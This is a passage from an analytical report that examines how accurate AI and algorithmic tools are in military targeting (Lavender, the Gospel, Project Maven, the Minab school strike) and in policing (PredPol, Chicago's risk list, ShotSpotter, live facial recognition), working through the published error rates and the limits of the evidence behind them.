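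Comparing the database with Lavender's list would come closer to testing the tool's accuracy, but only if analysts had identified the dead independently of Lavender. If the database listed someone as a fighter because of a Lavender rating, a match would not be independent evidence that the rating was correct.

### The Gospel and claims about civilian harm

The Gospel, which marks buildings rather than people, has no comparable accuracy figure. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the Israeli military's claim that the system helped identify enemy combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, though critics called it unproven. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, at least 3,500 of them since a truce ended on 1 December. These numbers show how fast the army could act on targets, but not what share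 of the buildings had a military use.

To support the claim about civilians, the military would need to compare strikes on buildings that the Gospel suggested with similar strikes that analysts planned without it, and count the deaths in both groups by the same rules. A fall in deaths per strike would not be enough if the tool also led to many more strikes.

Estimates of how many civilians are near a target can also be wrong. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a map that Israeli officers showed to journalists in October 2023. It divided Gaza into 620 sections and used the locations of more than a million phones to colour each section by how much of its population had left. Before the war, Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions for about 2.3 million people. A section with no active phones may therefore still contain people who have no phone or whose battery is flat. +972 reports that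 software used to estimate the number of civilians in each house was inaccurate. If the software estimates four people in a home that holds ten, an officer may approve a strike that the correct number would have ruled out, even when the target is correctly identified as a fighter.

### Maven's test results

Early accounts of Project Maven put the accuracy of its object recognition at about 80%. In a later comparison by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Maven's figure could fall to around 30% in snow. The difference between 80% and 60% may not mean the software got worse, because the two figures may refer to different objects, sensors or landscapes.

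The first models did even worse in unfamiliar places. Their detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, according to *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Shabibi takes some figures from *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. A model that has learned what vehicles look like on dry ground may not recognise them under snow or trees.

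"Correctly identifies a tank 60% of the time" seems to mean that the software detects 60% of real tanks, which would make the miss rate 40%. The figure would then leave out how many lorries and farm vehicles the software labels as tanks. Without the number of false detections, the software's precision, the share of its tank detections that are correct, cannot be calculated.

A tool that misses a larger share of tanks than people do can still find more in total, because it can search more images. CSIS quotes an estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day's imagery from Maxar's satellites. But the benefit depends on how the analysts work. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks. If analysts look only at Maven's boxes and recognise 84% of the real tanks in them, they find about 50. If analysts and Maven both search all the images, and their mistakes are independent, they find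 about 94 between them, but this saves no analyst time.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer accuracy rate for the version it used in Iran. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Shabibi that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes includes no error rate.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's study, a joint project of Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's arrival. The US military introduced Maven's models at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017, after training them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

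Bot Mutiny gives these counts from the study:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher number of deaths per strike.

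The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but that rise could be due to chance. If the strikes are treated as random draws, the difference of about six percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. The number of strikes grew far too much for chance to explain.

Other things changed besides Maven. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. Commanders had also needed near certainty that the target was present. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

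Strikes were increasing before Maven arrived. In November 2017, Defense One's *US Airstrikes Soar in Somalia* (2017) reported that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had tracked nearly 30 that year, about a dozen more than the Pentagon acknowledged. The Soufan Center's *The United States at War in Somalia* (2018) lists 31 publicly confirmed air strikes in 2017, a record at the time, and 45 in 2018. The study splits its data in December, so its "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules. If those rules caused the whole increase, the comparison would understate their effect.

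It would help to divide the data into three periods: before the rules changed, between that change and Maven's arrival, and after Maven arrived. Even then, the last period would combine Maven's effect with every other change since late 2017. It would be better to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi himself calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from a large enough sample.

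His statement that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm in Somalia is a fair answer to advocates who say it does. But the data cannot show that Maven increased harm per strike either, because the tool may have prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more. The extra strikes are consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets and processing them faster. If a tool doubles the number of strikes without changing the error rate, twice as many civilians may die.

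### Barisha

One strike in which Maven's role is known took place near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts from Manson's book that Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were going home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

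The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated the case, but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and a test would count that as a success. But the commander still had to judge whether the people inside were a threat, so the detection created a new chance of error. A model with a lower miss rate can therefore lead to more civilian deaths if commanders treat vehicles near a raid as hostile. It can also save soldiers' lives when the vehicle it finds is carrying fighters.

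### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. The newspaper also reported that the school's site had once been part of the base, and that investigators still had to establish who had failed to verify the data (New York Times, 2026). The Washington Post (2026) reported, citing its own sources, that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Just Security traces the error to outdated target coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

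Bloomberg later interviewed people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises their account of how the record went out of date. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

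The same sources said Maven recommended the site for attack, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Maven had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much, and some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, and Central Command's team of such specialists had shrunk from ten people to one. Erfan, who writes a partisan newsletter, blames AI in his headline but also cites outdated intelligence and staff cuts in the article.

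A wrong target can come out of a process in which every piece of software does what its designers intended. Reduced to its main steps, the account looks like this:

1. Analysts record a compound as a military site.
2. Builders separate part of it, which becomes a school, but nobody updates the record.
3. The software matches the building to its record correctly.
4. It recommends the building because the record says "military".
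5. A reviewer compares the recommendation with the same record and finds no conflict.
6. The missile hits the building that the planners selected.

A test of step 3 or step 6 would find no error, and neither would a test of step 4 if its labels came from the same database. Only newer evidence from outside the database, such as a recent image or a visit, could reveal the mistake.

An error rate per building would also give little idea of the harm. Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. If all 12 had a military use, the planners were right about 12 of 13 structures, or 92%, but the strike on the school killed more than 150 people.

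Minab also doesn't show how often the campaign's target data were wrong. One wrong target among the 1,000 or more that US forces struck in the first 24 hours would be at most 0.1%, but nobody has published a check of the others. The school became known because so many children died there, and a less deadly mistake, such as a strike on an empty warehouse, might never be discovered.

### Who or what was at fault

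Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. The update does not establish that the earlier version malfunctioned, because Palantir may just have seen a way to improve it.

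Another account puts more blame on commanders. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg reported that staff expected Maven to flag stale data and it did not. Both reports could be true, because a general warning that a file is years old is different from a specific warning that the building is now a school, and the reports may concern different software. If CNN's sources are right, better detection of old data would not have been enough, because people had already chosen to ignore such warnings.

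Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That criticism applies whether a person or a program proposed the target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. His view is an informed guess, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by late October. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that, contrary to early reports, a chatbot such as Claude was apparently not decisive in choosing the target.

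### Whether AI could have prevented it

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. His sources, including former military officials, said that human analysts had missed gradual changes in satellite images and public information about the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. Computer vision can compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but reviewers would normally have requested this only if they had already noticed something odd. It is unclear whether anyone did.

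His article appeared in March, six months before Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. The article's conclusion that early speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong" now looks too strong, but its argument about prevention does not depend on that conclusion and seems sound.

Suppose a target list has 1,000 sites, 20 of which have changed from military to civilian use. A tool compares recent images of every site with old ones and flags 90% of the changed sites and 10% of the unchanged ones. Analysts then re-examine 116 sites, 18 of which have changed. The tool misses the other two changed sites, so they stay on the list. A precision of 16% would be alarming if each flag led to a strike, but here each flag only leads analysts to check a site again. The same kind of software is therefore much safer for removing targets from a list than for adding them.

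The calculation assumes that the changes are visible from above and that analysts act on the warnings. A school that opens inside an unaltered barracks might look the same in every image. CNN's account gives reason to doubt that analysts act on warnings when commanders are in a hurry. Albergotti also points out that automation makes more strikes possible, so it could cause many deadly errors even if each strike were less likely to go wrong. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned in the same article against relying too heavily on machine outputs and cutting human review short.

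### Official and outside counts of the dead

Counts of civilian deaths provide an independent check on claims that a tool reduces harm, but the size of the disagreement varies greatly:

| Strikes | Official US figure for civilian deaths | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, 2017 | 0 | 0–15 in air strikes and 0–10 in other attacks |
| Somalia, 2007 to early 2020 | 2 | 71–139 |
| Minab school, 2026 | No published figure found | 156, 157 or 168 deaths |

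The Pentagon told Congress that it had killed no civilians in Somalia in 2017, according to Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019), and Amnesty disputed this after investigating five strikes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* gives two ranges for that year. Both start at zero because the Bureau allows for the possibility that reports of civilian deaths were mistaken, so its data do not by themselves refute the Pentagon. The gap between AFRICOM's and Airwars' figures, which cover a longer period, is larger, but the two organisations use different methods and rules for classifying the dead.

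The counts for Minab are much closer. *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites the Iranian authorities' total of 168 dead. An early statement from the Iranian judiciary's news agency gave at least 110 schoolchildren killed but then listed 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120. An internet blackout made it harder for outsiders to check. Amnesty International's own later count was 156 dead, including more than 120 children, and a UN fact-finding mission reported 157, including 123 children. The Iranian total is about 7% higher than the UN mission's. In all the counts, most of the dead were children.

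The dead at a school on a known date are easier to count than those in remote villages, where fighters and civilians may be hard to tell apart. Counting civilian deaths in Gaza is also difficult because its health ministry does not separate civilians from combatants. NZ Herald reported a ministry total of 45,000 deaths, more than half of them women and children. The Israeli military replied that Hamas controls the ministry and that the ministry's data contain inconsistencies and false findings. But +972 wrote in April 2024 that the army had relied almost exclusively on the ministry's figures since the start of the war. Even a complete list of the dead would not give Lavender's error rate unless it also recorded which people the tool had flagged and who had died beside them.

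## Crime forecasts in trials and in daily use

Outsiders can check crime forecasts more easily than military targeting tools, because each forecast specifies a place and a time, and crime reports later show whether police recorded anything there. The developers of PredPol, the best-known product, ran a randomised trial in which its method predicted up to twice as much crime as human analysts did. Journalists who audited PredPol found that fewer than one forecast in 200 was right.

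### How PredPol chose its boxes

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, used the type, time and address of each crime that police had recorded. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe the version they tested. It divided a police district into squares of 150 by 150 metres, estimated a crime rate for each, and marked the 20 highest on a map for the next shift. The method comes from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. For each square, it calculates:

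rate = *μ* + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of *θω*e^(−*ωt*)

Here *μ* is the square's background rate, estimated from the past 365 days, and *t* is the number of days since a given crime. *θ* is the number of further crimes each crime is expected to trigger, and *ω* sets how quickly this effect fades. Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, and *θ* and *ω* are both 0.1. A burglary then adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the rate, which doubles it. About half of that increase is left after a week, and about 5% after a month.

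The background rate seems to have influenced the forecasts most. The daily forecast mostly sent officers back to the same busy blocks. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, 97% of one day's boxes reappeared the next day, and 62% were still there 30 days later.

### The developers' trial

Mohler and colleagues first tested accuracy in ways that kept patrols from affecting the result. In two divisions in Kent, England, an analyst and the software each placed 20 boxes per 12-hour shift over 58 days in 2013, and police sent no patrols to either set. In Southwest, a random draw decided each day whether officers received the analyst's map or the software's. The researchers scored each method on the days when officers had the other map.

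In Maidstone, the software predicted 9.8% of the targeted crimes and the analysts predicted 6.8%. The figures were 6.8% and 4.0% in Sevenoaks, and 4.7% and 2.1% in Southwest. The software's share was therefore 1.4 to 2.2 times the analysts'.

The analysts did not set a very high standard. In Southwest, marking the squares with the most crimes in the previous seven days would have caught 2.9%, slightly more than the analyst did, though that could be chance. The trial did not score a map of the past year's busiest squares, which would have been a better comparison for software whose boxes rarely moved. The paper does cite tests on past data in which statistical models beat maps of long-term hot spots.

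The second part of the trial measured the effect on crime. On 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions, officers received either the software's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and officers were told to spend their spare time in the boxes marked on the map. The paper reports that patrols using the software's forecasts cut crime by 7.4%.

In the paper, this reduction is relative to no patrols in the boxes, but CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, describes it as relative to patrols based on analysts' predictions. The researchers estimated how daily crime varied with the minutes officers spent in boxes. At the average patrol time, this implied 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58. The estimated effect for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant. The difference between the two estimates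 is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Patrol time was also not randomly assigned. Officers have less spare time on days with many crimes, so low patrol time would coincide with high crime even if patrols deterred nobody. Comparing the days randomly assigned to each map avoids this problem. In Foothill, police recorded 346 targeted crimes on 62 days with the software's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 crimes a day. The trial is good evidence that the software chose better boxes than the analysts did, but weak evidence that using it reduced crime.

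The paper discloses that five of the seven researchers held stock in PredPol, including two who had co-founded it. The remaining two researchers worked for the police forces in the trial.

### The Plainfield audit

To check such forecasts independently, auditors need to know which forecast areas police visited, since a patrol may have deterred the predicted crime. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) drew on forecasts that its reporters had found on an unprotected server, covering 38 police agencies. Only police in Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a few days of patrol data. Most of the other agencies said they had no such data or that it was not public.

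Plainfield's records showed so few visits that the reporters at first thought the data were incomplete. Police officials explained that the department had bought the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. Plainfield was therefore an unintended silent test, much like the one in Kent.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* reported the results in 2023. The software made 23,760 forecasts between 25 February and 18 December 2018, about 80 a day. Each forecast was for one type of crime, in a box of about 500 by 500 feet, during a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. The reporters excluded the 129 forecasts whose boxes officers had visited and compared the other 23,631 with crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime on type, place and time.

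For robbery and aggravated assault, 32 of 5,722 forecasts were right, or 0.6%. For burglary, 0.1% of 10,141 were right. Adding the visited boxes back in made no significant difference. The Markup enlarged the boxes to 600 by 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which made forecasts more likely to count as right. It published its code and data so others can repeat the analysis.

Geolitica did not respond to the findings. Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police said, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." The company's website quoted a retired Plainfield sergeant who recalled a robbery ten feet from a forecast location, but Guarino did not know of the incident. With 80 boxes a day, even a poor method would probably get some hits, so a single success is weak evidence.

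### Comparing the forecasts with random boxes

The trial measured how much better the software was than analysts, while the audit measured how often predictions were right. A method can be right twice as often as its rival and still be wrong 99% of the time. The two results are easier to compare if we know how often randomly placed boxes would have been right.

Plainfield has a land area of 6.02 square miles, according to Union County (2019), so a box of 600 by 600 feet covers about 0.21% of it. Police recorded 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in 297 days, or 0.22 per shift. A random box therefore had about a 0.047% chance of containing one of these crimes during its shift. Of 5,722 random boxes, two or three would have been right, compared with 32 of the software's.

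The same calculation works for burglary and for the silent tests in the trial. Mohler and colleagues do not report precision, but dividing the crimes caught by the number of boxes gives a close estimate:

| Place and crimes | Forecasts that were right | Random boxes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, several types | 2.6% | 0.03% | 85 |
| Sevenoaks, several types | 1.7% | 0.03% | 56 |
| Los Angeles Southwest, burglary and vehicle crime | 1.0% | 0.28% | 3.5 |
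| Plainfield, robbery and aggravated assault | 0.6% | 0.05% | 12 |
| Plainfield, burglary | 0.1% | 0.04% | 2 to 4 |

The developers' own data imply that about 99% of the software's boxes in Southwest contained no targeted crime. Precision was lower in Plainfield partly because each forecast there had to match a narrower type of crime. If victims reported only 41% of robberies and assaults, the true precision for those crimes would be about 1.4%, but the precision of random boxes would rise by the same factor.

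The Markup concluded that the software was slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". That is a reasonable description of its burglary forecasts, but its robbery and assault forecasts were twelve times better than chance, so it had a real ability to pick out places at risk of those crimes.

However, random boxes are easy to beat. Maidstone Division covers 393 square kilometres, and the ratio of 85 may be high largely because crime is concentrated in a small part of it. The analyst there achieved a ratio of 60 without the software. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. When her department raised its concerns, the company warned that the software might not be very effective where there was little crime.

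Even a correct forecast rarely puts an officer at the scene. Recorded visits in Plainfield lasted about 20 minutes, or 3% of a shift. At a precision of 0.6%, an officer who visited a box at a random time would be there during a robbery or assault about once in 6,000 visits. The forecasts are therefore useful mainly if visits deter crime. A wasted visit does little harm if officers only park and wait, but the criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup that "bad things could happen" wherever police are sent.

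Geolitica was due to cease operations at the end of 2023, though it announced no closure on its website. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol platform. SoundThinking said it had not bought the crime-prediction code, so the Plainfield results do not measure the accuracy of SoundThinking's product.

### Independent evaluations in Louisiana and Europe

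Other evaluations have tested whether police forces that use forecasts end up with less crime. RAND, an American research institute, evaluated an experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no significant change in property crime. Saunders and colleagues note that the forecasts may not have worked, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect, or some police districts may not have carried it out as planned.

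European results are similarly modest. The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System forecasts crime in squares of 125 by 125 metres. The Dutch Police Academy's evaluation of its pilots in 2017 found no clear evidence that it reduced burglary. Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg tested PRECOBS, a program that issues an alert for the surrounding area after certain burglaries. The Max Planck Institute in Freiburg evaluated the pilot and concluded that any reduction in burglary was probably moderate and hard to establish. Both evaluations measured the combined effect of the forecasts and the police response, so they do not give an error rate for the forecasts alone.

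### Chicago's list of people

The first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List scored people by how many of their co-arrestees were later murdered, and by how many murder victims had been arrested with one of those co-arrestees. Police staff then adjusted the list using department intelligence, so the 426 people on it were not exactly those with the highest scores.

Three people on the list were murdered in the following year, a precision of 0.7%. Saunders and colleagues write that people on the list were 233 times more likely to be murdered than the average resident, but their comparison rate is for residents without a criminal record. With 405 murders among about 2.7 million people, the ratio to the true average is about 47. Because this rests on only three deaths, the underlying ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 140.

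The RAND researchers mainly wanted to find out whether being on the list changed what happened to people, so they compared those on it with similar people who were not. People on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot or murdered, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, a figure based on only nine arrests. Police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. If so, arrests cannot independently confirm that the list was right.

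*CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (Chicago Police Department, 2016) states that RAND studied the effect of an early programme and did not test the model. This is correct, and the RAND paper acknowledges it. The police added that version 5 of the model was "more than 3 times as accurate", but did not name the measure. RAND's Jessica Saunders told *Chicago* magazine that her findings could still apply to the newer version. One finding was that officers received little training in what the list meant.

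The model's developers at the Illinois Institute of Technology reported a much better result for a later version, with 29% of the top 400 people becoming involved in gun violence within 18 months. But in *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, Hollywood, one of the RAND researchers, describes the final model's performance figures as self-reported and says that the police never validated the models in operation. The police mentioned "repeated quantitative evaluations" in their statement, but the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

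The inspector general also found errors in the data, such as crimes recorded after the supposed offender's death. Arrests raised a person's score even if a court later acquitted them. Users misunderstood the scores. About 16% of the people scored by version 5 were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the share of gang members and associates at about 95%, and an intelligence officer thought it was 100%. From March 2015, police referred to the scores in arrest reports, which outside agencies could read.

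A later model shows that forecasts about people can be considerably more precise. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) used Chicago police records to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. They tested the model on a later period not used in training. Almost 17% of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk were shot, 106 times the citywide rate. They chose being shot as the outcome to avoid the problems with arrest records. The predicted risks were right on average for each demographic group.

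Even so, about 415 of the 500 were not shot, and the other 85 or so made up only 2% of the city's 4,244 shooting victims in that period. Heller and colleagues propose using the forecasts to offer social services and warn against using them to direct law enforcement. They calculate that a programme that halved these 500 people's risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person, even though most of them would not have been shot without it.

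## Gunshot alerts and face matches under audit

A gunshot alert or a face match is already right or wrong when police receive it, while a crime forecast can be checked only against later events. Officers can settle many face matches on the spot by asking the person for identification, but a match from a suspect's photo may stay in doubt until a trial, or permanently. At the scene of a supposed shooting, officers often find no evidence of whether a gun was fired.

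### How ShotSpotter produces an alert

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes how the best-known gunshot detector works. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a microphone 170 metres farther from a gun than another picks up the shot half a second later. The difference in arrival time between two microphones places the source somewhere along a curve, and more microphones narrow it to a spot.

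A company employee checks the software's classification by listening to the recording and looking at the shape of the sound wave and the number of sensors that picked it up. In New York, reviewers dismiss most sounds. In June 2023, alerts reached the city's police an average of 43 seconds after the sound, according to the New York City Comptroller.

### Where the 97% comes from

SoundThinking says ShotSpotter is 97% accurate, a figure repeated in Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). That figure accounts only for errors that customers report.

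New York's records show what this does. In June 2023 officers answered 940 alerts:

| What officers concluded | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Could not confirm | 771 | 82% |

The company's method would have given an accuracy of 95% if police had reported all 47 unfounded alerts to it, and 97% if they had reported only 28. In both cases, the 771 alerts that nobody could confirm would count as correct, because an officer who finds no evidence of gunfire has no error to report.

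### Chicago's audit

Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 gunshot alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those (10.9%) were crimes probably involving a gun. The audit's summary gives 9.1%, which is the share of all 50,176 alerts. The dispatch database tagged 8,379 alerts as duplicates, almost the same number as had no recorded outcome. If these were largely the same records, 10.9% is the fairer figure.

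Neither percentage is a strict minimum for the share of alerts that followed real gunfire, because the auditors counted some cases that may not have involved any. They included charges of illegal gun possession, which could result from an officer responding to a firework and finding a passer-by with an unlicensed pistol. They also included every homicide, because the data did not show which ones involved a gun.

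The records contain even less information about the maximum. Officers closed 29,480 alerts, about 70% of those with an outcome, under a code for "other police service", which does not show whether they thought someone had fired a gun.

Police recorded stopping 1,740 people after 1,056 of the alerts, and recovered at least one gun after 152 of them. The actual number of stops was probably higher, because the auditors could count only stop reports whose event number matched an alert. Some other stop reports mentioned how often alerts occurred in the area rather than a particular alert. If officers become more suspicious of people in areas with frequent alerts, false alerts can add to suspicion of people who were nowhere near the sound.

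### New York's audit and the contract

The New York City Comptroller examined gunshot alerts from eight months in 2022 and 2023. The share of alerts confirmed was 20% in July 2022 and 17% that September, then between 8% and 13% in each of the first six months of 2023. The auditors chose which months to examine, so the results may not apply to the whole period of use.

ShotSpotter nevertheless met its contract target in most of the city. The contract requires it to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire and locate it within 25 metres, leaving out silenced weapons and small-calibre rounds. Police and the company calculate performance as follows:

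performance = alerts / (alerts + shootings not detected + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts every alert as a success, including false ones. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 shootings that the system did not detect or that reviewers dismissed. This gives a rate of 88%. A thousand extra false alerts would have raised it to 92%, above the target. The company owes the city a credit when it misses the target often enough, so it has a financial incentive to send an alert when a reviewer is unsure.

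The 213 misses were all confirmed shootings, so a fair calculation would count only confirmed alerts too. If police confirmed between 8% and 20% of Manhattan's alerts, as in the citywide samples, the system caught between 36% and 59% of confirmed shootings there. The system performed worst in Manhattan. The company blamed noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, and said it had moved and replaced sensors. By the first half of 2023, all five boroughs were above 90% on the contract's measure.

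Even the count of missed shootings depends on residents, because police learn about a miss from a 911 call or a patrol. Chicago's inspector general cites a 2020 study of St. Louis in which 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the sensors arrived. If people stop calling because they expect the sensors to alert police, fewer misses are recorded and the contract score rises.

### The reply and the range the data allow

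SoundThinking argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that critics wrongly assume a high number of false alerts, and that an unconfirmed alert is not a false one. The objection is sound, because a revolver leaves no casings on the ground, a shooter can pick casings up, and a bullet that hits nobody may leave no trace that an officer can find in the dark. New York police add that later investigation may confirm a shooting after officers have closed the alert, but they do not collect data on how often this happens.

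Research on 911 calls gives SoundThinking some support, but less than it first appears to. A 2016 study cited by the inspector general found that only 12.4% of gunfire incidents in Washington, D.C. led to a call, but its record of gunfire came from ShotSpotter. If half of the ShotSpotter alerts were wrong and nobody called about the false ones, the true share would be about 25%.

Based on New York's data for June 2023, the share of gunshot alerts that were real gunfire could be anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95%, if every unconfirmed alert was real. Even 13% may be slightly too high, because police accept a 911 call about a shooting as confirmation, and the caller and the sensors may both have mistaken a firework for gunfire.

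Critics who call 87% of alerts false therefore claim too much, as does a company that calls 97% of them correct. But even if every unconfirmed alert was genuine, officers who answered an alert that month found evidence of a shooting about one time in eight. They spent 427 hours on the other alerts, counting one officer per alert. To judge whether that is a poor use of officers' time, the city would need to know how often they find such evidence after 911 calls about gunfire, which the audit does not report.

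New York police reject confirmed shootings as the measure of success, arguing that alerts get officers to victims faster. In June 2023 officers reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call about outdoor shots. Police said the real advantage was larger because callers hesitate before dialling. Of the 122 confirmed shootings, 33 had no 911 call, so without the sensors officers might have reached those scenes much later or not at all. These benefits are real, but they would exist at almost any precision. Chicago's inspector general cites a study of 68 large metropolitan counties that found no significant effect of ShotSpotter on gun homicides or arrests.

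### Two uses of face matching

Live facial recognition compares everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist, typically of hundreds or thousands of people. If a face is similar enough, nearby officers receive an alert. A retrospective search starts with one picture, such as a still from a shop's camera, and looks for that person in a large collection. In the UK, that collection is the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to a 2026 briefing from POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. The software lists the most similar faces, an operator checks them, and a possible match goes to an investigator.

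The first use compares many faces with a short list, and the second compares one face with a very long list. Live scanning has grown quickly. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) describes an analysis by the consultancy Leapwise, which found that police in England and Wales had scanned 13.3 million faces since 2015 and that about three-quarters of the deployments took place in 2024 and 2025.

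### False alerts per face and per alert

Police in Western Australia tested live facial recognition from June to October 2026. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) gives the force's totals. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* gives totals for Essex Police in England. London's Metropolitan Police published similar figures in an annual report for the year to September 2025.

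| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong alerts per face | Wrong alerts per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.00026% | 1.6% |
| London | about 3.1 million | about 2,000 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |

Western Australia's police quoted an error rate of 0.00065%, which is in effect a false positive rate. The share of alerts that were wrong (100% minus the precision) is nearly 5,000 times higher, although both figures come from the same nine mistakes. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports that Civil Liberties Australia disputes the force's calculation.

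Even the less flattering figure is fairly good, since about 97% of the Western Australian alerts were right by the force's own count. Only about one scan in 5,000 led to a correct alert, so precision could be this high only because the false positive rate was tiny. The 3.1% error rate is still imprecise, because nine errors in 292 alerts are compatible with a long-run rate from about 1.4% to 6%.

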